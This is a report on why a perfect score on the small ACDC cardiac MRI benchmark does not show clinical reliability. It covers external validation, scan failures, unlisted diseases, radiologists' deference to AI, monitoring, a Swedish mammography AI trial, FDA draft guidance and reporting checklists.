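| Amyloidosis | 0.966 (0.939–0.986) | not a class | not a class | not a class |

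The Beijing and Henan figures for hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy come from the second stage, so they measure only how well the program separates these diseases from other non-ischaemic ones.

Ischaemic disease has the lowest AUC in every column, and in Münster dilated cardiomyopathy is almost as low. Both are easy to tell from a normal heart in ACDC because its class definitions leave a gap in ejection fraction between these diseases and normal hearts. The Münster program often labelled both diseases as normal and also confused them with each other. Amirrajab and colleagues give borderline enlargement of the left ventricle as one reason.

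An AUC of 0.84 describes performance on one disease at a time and does not mean 84% accuracy. ACDC's accuracy measures how often a program picks the right one of five diagnoses. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. Calling every patient normal would give an accuracy of 60% on the Münster test set, compared with 20% on ACDC.

If the program's scores for ischaemic patients and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.84, one possible cut-off finds 76% of the ischaemic patients and clears 76% of the others. In Münster, the program would flag 133 of the 175 patients with ischaemic cardiomyopathy and 215 of the 892 without it, so a flag would be right 38% of the time. For amyloidosis, the AUC is 0.966, and under the same assumption both shares rise to about 90%. But only 68 test patients have amyloidosis, so a flag would still be right only 38% of the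 time.

Jacob's and Qu's groups also report plain accuracy. The last column gives the Wilson interval for each result.

| Test | Patients | Classes | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, cross-validation | 1,337 | 4 | 77.8% | 75% to 80% |
| Beijing, first stage | 365 | 3 | 85.8% | 82% to 89% |
| Henan, first stage | 275 | 3 | 72.4% | 67% to 77% |
| Beijing, second stage | 155 | 5 | 83.2% | 77% to 88% |
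| Henan, second stage | 159 | 5 | 73.0% | 66% to 79% |

All five intervals lie below 92.9%, the lower limit of the interval for a perfect score on ACDC. Several well-resourced groups, with far more training data than ACDC offers, remain well short of 100% on hospital patients. The programs and diseases differ, so these results don't show how an ACDC program would do on the same patients.

Some errors are serious. In Jacob's study, specificity for the normal class was 0.908, so the program classified about 9% of the 769 people with a disease as normal. Adding unlabelled normal hearts to the training data cut that share to about 4%.

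Errors in the two stages of Qu's system also compound. If staff set the first stage to clear 90% of patients without non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy, it finds 65% of the Henan patients who have it. If the second stage then identifies the correct disease in 73% of those, only about 48% of the patients get the right diagnosis. The true figure may be higher, since patients who are easy for the first stage to detect are probably easier for the second to diagnose.

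General-purpose AI models did much worse. *CardioLens* (2026) tested 24 models that accept images, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on examinations of 585 patients from the same Beijing hospital, with diagnoses taken from discharge records. Most scored below 30% on diagnosis, and the models often defaulted to common diseases. They had no extra training for the task and saw only selected slices, so specialised systems or newer models may do better. Three of the models improved substantially when the researchers gave them the correct findings in words, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in reading the images. The Istanbul radiologists' language model, which reached 92.5% on ACDC, also received measurements instead of images.

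### Getting usable images to the program

Suppose a 60-year-old woman with undiagnosed amyloidosis goes to hospital because she is short of breath. The hospital has a program that diagnosed all 50 ACDC test patients correctly.

Patients have to hold their breath while the scanner collects cine images. This is hard for breathless patients, so some of their slices may be blurred or missing. ACDC's organisers supplied a usable examination for every patient, so accuracy on ACDC doesn't account for patients whose scans the program can't process.

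In *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements* (2022), the researchers excluded 244 of 4,533 patients (about 5%) because their images were incomplete or unretrievable. Automatic outlining then failed in 53 of 5,316 examinations (1.0%), almost always because of congenital heart disease or poor images. Even if the program had been right about every examination it could process, it would have given a correct answer for only about 94% of all 4,533 patients.

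A program can also outline the heart incorrectly. In *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, automated checks flagged 5,082 participants (17.0%) for unusual measurements or volume curves. Reviewers accepted 35% to 45% of the flagged cases in each category and rejected the rest. By contrast, reviewers in *Quality control of cardiac magnetic resonance imaging segmentation, feature tracking, aortic flow* judged 97.0% to 99.9% of automatic heart outlines from the UK Biobank good or acceptable, but the researchers had first removed studies with missing images.

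Failure rates for other kinds of scan are similarly low but seldom zero:

- *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of systems that look for brain haemorrhage on CT, gives technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2%.
- In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, which covered 5,042 CT examinations, a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs rejected 34 images. The evaluators could not find out why.
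- *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of brain haemorrhage at several centres, left out every scan that any of the AI services failed to process. The researchers acknowledge that this could overstate how well the services work in practice.

Some groups build checks into the program itself. *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis* (Mariscal-Harana, Asher and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that picks the right cine images out of a full examination, outlines the heart and then checks the outline for gaps or impossible anatomy. It corrects simple faults, such as part of the stomach labelled as heart, and flags the others for a clinician.

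One model was trained on patients from two British hospitals. Its outlines of the heart muscle agreed better with experts' outlines on ACDC, with a median Dice score of 87.4%, than on other patients from those two hospitals (85.5%). At Duke University Hospital in the United States the score was 83.0%, though experts there followed a somewhat different outlining convention. ACDC's images may be easier to outline than a hospital's everyday ones.

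The woman's images also have to reach the program. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 imaging algorithms that it developed, more than 10,000 times a week in total. Software reads the description attached to each series of images and sends the series to the appropriate algorithm. One week, runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because the description of the series had changed and the software no longer recognised it. Staff noticed from a weekly count and ran the algorithm on request until they had corrected the software's rules.

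A program may also need images that the hospital did not take. The Münster system requires scar images and two kinds of cine images, and its developers excluded patients who did not have all of them. They could not test it on ACDC because that dataset does not include all of them either.

### A disease that is not on the list

The woman's images are good enough, but ACDC has no class for amyloidosis, so the program suggests the nearest match, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The Münster program might have identified her disease, but it too gives every patient one of its five labels, including patients with myocarditis or a congenital defect.

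The clinical studies mostly avoid this problem by leaving such patients out. Amirrajab and colleagues excluded mixed findings, uncertain diagnoses and rare conditions, as well as reports on which the language models disagreed. They started with 8,000 examinations and ended with 2,055 patients, about a quarter of that number. Some of the excluded examinations were follow-up scans of the same people, so the program might work for more than a quarter of the hospital's patients, but the study tested it only on those who met its criteria.

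Qu and colleagues list 181 patients with other diseases, 177 of them in Beijing, but include none of them in the diagnostic tests. The 177 make up 8.3% of the Beijing patients. If the first stage is right for 85.8% of patients with a listed diagnosis and can't be right for the others, its accuracy on the whole group is at most 79%. Other diseases could be more or less common in everyday practice, because the researchers collected patients with rare diseases over a longer period than the rest.

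Amirrajab and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" class or measuring the program's uncertainty, so that it could pass such patients to a doctor. They have not yet tested either. They also caution that a rival system's AUCs of nearly 1.0 may reflect the choice of patients and the possible exclusion of borderline cases.

### How the doctor responds

A radiologist now sees the program's suggestion of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Accuracy on ACDC measures the program's answers, but the woman's treatment depends on what the radiologist does with them.

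Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 90 of 100 patients, a program is right about 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 patients, with the program right about 8 and the radiologist right about 18. A radiologist who defers to the program in half of these disagreements corrects 4 errors and introduces 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Deferring improves accuracy only if the radiologist is more than 2.25 times as likely to defer when the program is right as when it is wrong. A radiologist who has read that the program scored 100% on a test set will probably defer too readily.

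In practice, doctors overrule these systems. The meta-analysis of brain haemorrhage detection reports that users overrode between 15% and 23% of results from seven commercial products. Each product's override rate was higher than both its false positive rate and its false negative rate, so some of the overridden results must have been right. Users of one system overrode 17.3% of its results, although it was wrong for only 5.8% of patients without a haemorrhage and 11.2% of those with one. At least 6% of all its results were therefore correct but overridden. This is a rough estimate because the figures may come from different groups of patients.

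A doctor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they rely on a system sensibly. Qu and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate reports that their system had written for 200 Beijing patients. The radiologists also scored how much the system raised their confidence in writing reports, on a scale up to 100. Junior radiologists averaged 94 and senior radiologists 87.5, so the doctors least able to spot an error gained the most confidence. The system was right only 71% of the time about whether the left ventricle's pumping function was normal, and 61% of the time about blood flow in the heart muscle. The researchers did not measure whether the radiologists' own reports became more accurate.

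Reliance on AI can also distort the evaluation. In the prospective study of brain haemorrhage, the radiologists could see the AI's results, and so could the experts who set the reference diagnoses. If the AI misled both, the error would count as a correct answer.

### Two kinds of error

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. If the program calls the woman's heart normal, the hospital may send her home. If it wrongly suggests hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, she will probably see a specialist, who may find the amyloidosis.

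Paciorek, von Schacky and colleagues (2024), in *Automated assessment of cardiac pathologies on cardiac MRI*, trained a network to separate normal from diseased hearts, using data from 200 people at a Munich heart centre. The data covered 16 diseases and included borderline cases, which they note ACDC excluded. On scar images from the held-out fifth of patients, the network was 88% accurate. It identified every diseased heart but only 38% of the normal ones.

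Suppose this network keeps the same rates on the Münster test patients, of whom 431 had a disease and 636 did not. It would find all 431 and wrongly flag 394 healthy people, for an accuracy of 63%. A program that cleared all 636 healthy people but missed 394 of the 431 sick ones would have the same accuracy. The network's errors would lead to many unnecessary follow-up tests, while the program's errors would be dangerous.

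A hospital can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off, but this increases the other kind, and the size of the trade-off varies from place to place. In Beijing, a cut-off that found 90% of the patients with non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy also correctly ruled out the disease in 86% of the others. In Henan, a cut-off that found 90% ruled it out in only 41% of the others, with an interval of 31% to 51%.

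Local testing doesn't always reveal problems in advance. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, one participant described a commercial product that the hospital had validated before buying, but that gave too many false positives once staff began to use it.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because doctors investigate the scans a program flags but may never return to those it has cleared. Evaluators reviewed only 2.2% of the examinations that the lung clot program had called negative, since checking all of them would have taken too long. Clots were present in only 1.6% of the examinations, so a small review might easily find no misses even if the program had made several.

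### After a change of scanner

A hospital may replace its scanner between a patient's first scan and her follow-up a year later. The program's accuracy in that hospital may then change, but its ACDC score won't reflect the change.

At the Mayo Clinic, automated alerts tell staff when images arrive from a new scanner model or when a setting falls outside the range seen before. Staff also compare recent images and patients with those used in development and review every algorithm once a year. The first algorithm went into use in 2019, but Cook and colleagues write that monitoring began in earnest only in spring 2024.

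These alerts show that the images have changed, but not whether the program has become less accurate. To check that, staff need the correct diagnoses, and the final reports are often the only source. Suppose a clinic scans 20 patients a week and the program's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% with the new scanner. Staff count how often the final report contradicts the program, and normally expect two contradictions a week. A standard control chart gives an alarm at three standard deviations above that, which here means seven or more. At the lower accuracy, this happens in only about 9% of weeks. The alarm would take 11 or 12 weeks on average, and by then the program would have made about 23 more errors than on the old scanner. If radiologists accept some of the program's wrong answers, there would be fewer contradictions and the alarm would come even later.

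Counting the cases where a model gives no answer is easier. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, researchers calculated the monthly share of examinations with no AI output, and the share in which the AI had analysed only some of the four standard images. They advised the developer to investigate if either share passed 10%. Under that limit, almost one patient in ten could go without an AI result before the researchers advised an investigation.

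Imaging AI has also worked well at the Mayo Clinic, where one algorithm outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain, and specialists correct the outlines before using them to make 3D images. The median time to finish a case was 19 minutes with an AI outline and 44 minutes when the algorithm had failed and the specialist started from scratch. Scans on which the algorithm fails may also be harder to outline by hand, so the true saving may be smaller.

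Before each full release, radiologists test the algorithm in the clinic's own workflow. Most of the 17 algorithms outline or process images, and none is listed as making a diagnosis. People review the output of all of them, and for some the clinic records whether radiologists accept, correct or reject each result. The specialist who corrects an artery outline can see its errors on the image, but a radiologist who receives only the diagnosis "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" has much less to check.

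## What evidence would support a claim of clinical reliability?

A claim of clinical reliability needs several kinds of study, because each resolves only some of the doubts about a program. The table lists the studies roughly in the order developers can carry them out.

| Study | What researchers do | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test with a confidence interval | Score the finished program once on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data | Whether the program works on new patients like the old ones | Other hospitals, borderline patients, unlisted diseases |
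| External validation at several hospitals | Score the unchanged program on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether accuracy depends on one hospital's scanners and patients | Whether that accuracy is any better than a doctor's |
| Comparison with clinicians | Have doctors and the program diagnose the same patients separately | Whether the program makes more errors than doctors do | Whether the result holds for live scans and busy staff |
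| Silent running | Run the program on every new scan, but hide its answers from the people treating the patients | Whether missing images, odd scans or changed scanner settings defeat it | How doctors respond to its answers |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients' scans the program helps to read | Whether using the program changes patients' care or health | Later versions, other hospitals, rare harms |
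| Monitoring in use | Track failures, disagreements and final diagnoses for as long as the program runs | Whether accuracy falls over time | Whether the program caused a change in patients' health, since there is no comparison group |

A score on ACDC's 50 test patients can supply only the internal test.

A comparison between a program and doctors can mislead if they diagnose different patients, because the program's patients may be easier. *QUADAS-C*, a tool for judging such comparisons, has reviewers check whether both sides diagnosed the same patients, or patients allocated at random, and whether either side could see the other's answers. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, it also covers comparisons of doctors working with and without a program. That comparison is more useful to a hospital, which will rarely let the program work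 alone.

Developers can try the program with a few doctors on real patients between silent running and a large trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (2022), known as DECIDE-AI, recommends this step for checking safety and how people use these systems. It also notes that few of them had yet shown a real benefit to patient care.

The order isn't a strict ranking, because a randomised trial at one hospital can provide less evidence about performance at other hospitals than an accuracy study at ten.

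### A study for a five-class heart MRI program

A company with a program that sorts heart MRI examinations into ACDC's five classes could run one study that combines external validation, a silent trial and a comparison with a simpler method.

The company recruits eight hospitals that supplied no training data, two for each of four scanner manufacturers. If every Philips patient came from one hospital, the researchers couldn't tell whether the scanner or the hospital caused the errors, which was a difficulty in Mo's test on M&Ms. Each hospital enrols every adult who has a heart MRI from the starting date onwards, so nobody can leave out difficult cases. The researchers add a category for patients with none of the five conditions and count any scan the program can't process as a failure.

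The reference diagnosis is the hardest part because it should be independent of the volumes that the program measures, and ACDC's labels largely depend on them. A panel of cardiologists would decide each diagnosis from scar images, heart ultrasound, blood tests, coronary angiograms and six months of follow-up, without seeing the program's answers or measurements. Complete independence is impossible, because the panel can't diagnose dilated cardiomyopathy without knowing that the ventricle is enlarged. But it can take the size from the ultrasound and use the other tests to judge the cause, which distinguishes an old infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy. A second panel should diagnose some of the same patients to show how often experts agree.

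The simple method is a logistic regression on ejection fraction, volumes and wall thickness, taken from the hospitals' ordinary reports. The company trains it on the same patients used to train the program. If the program can't beat the regression, the hospital has little reason to buy the program for diagnosis.

The number of patients should follow from the rarest class, because common classes dominate overall accuracy. Suppose that class is the abnormal right ventricle, with 5% of consecutive patients, and the program identifies 90% of them. A 95% interval about 10 points wide, from 84% to 94%, takes 140 such patients, and so 140 ÷ 0.05 = 2,800 patients in all. The 5% is an assumption, and the total is very sensitive to it:

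| Width of the interval | Patients needed in the rarest class | Total if the class is 2% | Total if 5% | Total if 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 35 | 1,750 | 700 | 350 |
| 10 points | 140 | 7,000 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 6 points | 385 | 19,250 | 7,700 | 3,850 |

These figures hold only if patients are independent, but patients at one hospital share its scanners and staff, so the program's successes and failures tend to cluster by hospital. To account for this, statisticians multiply the number of rare-class patients needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of rare-class patients per hospital and *r* is the correlation between two patients at the same hospital. With *r* at 0.02 and eight hospitals, the 140 rare-class patients become 211, and the total rises to about 4,200. With 16 hospitals the total would be about 3,300, so spreading the study across more hospitals reduces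 the number of patients needed.

The researchers register the program's version, cut-offs, analysis plan and passing criterion before enrolling the first patient. For example, they might require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity in the rarest class to be above 80%. A program that truly identifies 90% of those patients would pass about nine times in ten, and one that identifies 85% would pass a little more than a quarter of the time.

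With 4,200 patients, the comparison against the logistic regression can also detect a small difference in accuracy. If one method is right and the other wrong for a tenth of the patients, a lead of about one percentage point would be statistically significant. On ACDC, the lead would have to be at least 12 points.

At 20 scans a week, each of the eight hospitals would finish enrolling in about six months, with the follow-up still to come. The study would not show whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the program than without it.

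### A randomised trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening has this kind of evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI program sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

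The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 12% lower with AI than without it (1.55 vs. 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

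The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse. The researchers set the limit in advance at a rate 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is 18% higher, just within that limit.

Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms. The gain held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for non-invasive ones.

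Outcomes for women whose mammograms were read in ordinary screening are far better evidence of clinical reliability than an accuracy score, though several questions remain.

These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

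Combined with the detection rates, the same numbers give about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these apart or to show whether fewer women die.

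The result also comes from one product, version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A later version may perform better or worse. The comparison would be different in countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The agency asks companies to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate and to report results separately for important subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, disease severity, hospital and equipment. Test patients should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA generally considers one site inadequate and suggests that three geographically diverse American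 sites may be enough. It also says companies should fix the analysis in advance, avoid changing the model after seeing the test results, and compare the program with a doctor, another device or standard care on the same patients.

The FDA also warns about programs that reject poor images before making a diagnosis. The rejected cases may be the difficult ones, so a program that rejects more of them can look more accurate without being any better.

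André and colleagues write that the FDA requires companies to report intervals, but the FDA labels its draft guidance nonbinding and words its requests as recommendations. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices, including after changes in their inputs or setting (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

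Journals rely on checklists, and researchers have recently revised the main ones for AI:

- The *TRIPOD+AI statement* of 2024 has 27 items for studies that build or test a prediction model. It replaces the 2015 version, which researchers should no longer use.
- Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide questions for judging whether such a study is biased and whether it applies to the reader's patients. There are 34 of them, 16 on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it, by the count in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*.
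- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe 18 new or modified items, agreed with more than 240 experts and other interested people. Its 40 items include the planned sample size, and whether the data match the mix of disease among the intended patients.
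- CLAIM covers medical imaging. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, give the current version, which has 44 items.

*PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2026) updates a checklist specific to heart imaging. For randomised trials, the CONSORT-AI extension adds 14 items, including the program's version and an analysis of its errors (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*).

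Except for PROBAST+AI, these are mainly rules for reporting. A paper could satisfy every item of CLAIM with a test on 50 patients from one hospital if it described the test fully.

Many papers do not report the evidence needed to judge clinical reliability. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews that checked 421 imaging studies against the 2020 version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. The planned sample size, confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, and an analysis of wrongly classified cases were each missing from at least half of the studies. Compliance was higher after CLAIM appeared in 2020 than before, but it has not clearly improved since.

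A paper's claim to have followed a checklist is only moderately reliable. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. Of those papers, 59% reported following it but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked completed checklists item by item, an average of 81% of the claims were valid.

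Researchers seem confident in their results even when they don't report the uncertainty. Of the segmentation papers that Christodoulou and colleagues surveyed, 83% claimed to outperform the best existing methods, but only one gave a confidence interval.

### Are such studies too slow and costly?

Researchers can fairly reply that few university groups could run a study with thousands of patients, let alone a trial with 100,000. If journals required such studies for every new method, most methods would never be published. The Swedish researchers finished enrolling in December 2022 and published their main result more than three years later, by which time developers may have replaced the program they tested.

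The cost of these studies is a good reason to do the cheaper ones first. A group that has a score on ACDC can test the same program on M&Ms and report a confidence interval for both. A group with a hospital partner can use archived scans of consecutive patients. The evidence should match the risk. A program that outlines the heart for a radiologist to correct may need a comparison with manual outlining and good monitoring, while one that gives a diagnosis the radiologist can't easily check needs much more evidence. A group that could afford only the benchmark still can't justify a claim of clinical readiness.

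Small benchmarks are still useful for deciding which programs to test in a larger study. Suppose a hospital considers only programs that diagnose at least 47 of ACDC's 50 test patients correctly, and each program gets one attempt. A program with a true accuracy of 97% on such patients would pass 94% of the time, and one with 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. Benchmarks also let other groups check published code and find out with little effort when an elaborate method adds nothing to ejection fraction and volumes, as in Mo's experiments with heart motion.

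### Questions to ask about a score of 100%

| Question | Answer that would reassure |
|---|---|
| How many test patients had the rarest disease? | More than 100, with a confidence interval for each disease |
| Which patients did the researchers use to choose features, settings and the stopping point? | Only training patients, with nested cross-validation or a held-out test set |
| How many versions did they score on the test patients? | One, or a stated number and an interval widened to match |
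| Where did the test patients come from? | Several hospitals that supplied no training data, each enrolling every patient in turn |
| What happened to borderline cases, unlisted diseases and unusable scans? | They stayed in the study, and the results count them |
| Who decided the correct diagnosis? | Specialists who used more than heart volumes and had not seen the program's answers |
| How well did a simple classifier do with ejection fraction, volumes and wall thickness? | Clearly worse on the same patients, by a test the researchers planned in advance |
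| Do doctors make better decisions with the program? | Yes, in a study that compared them with doctors working without it |
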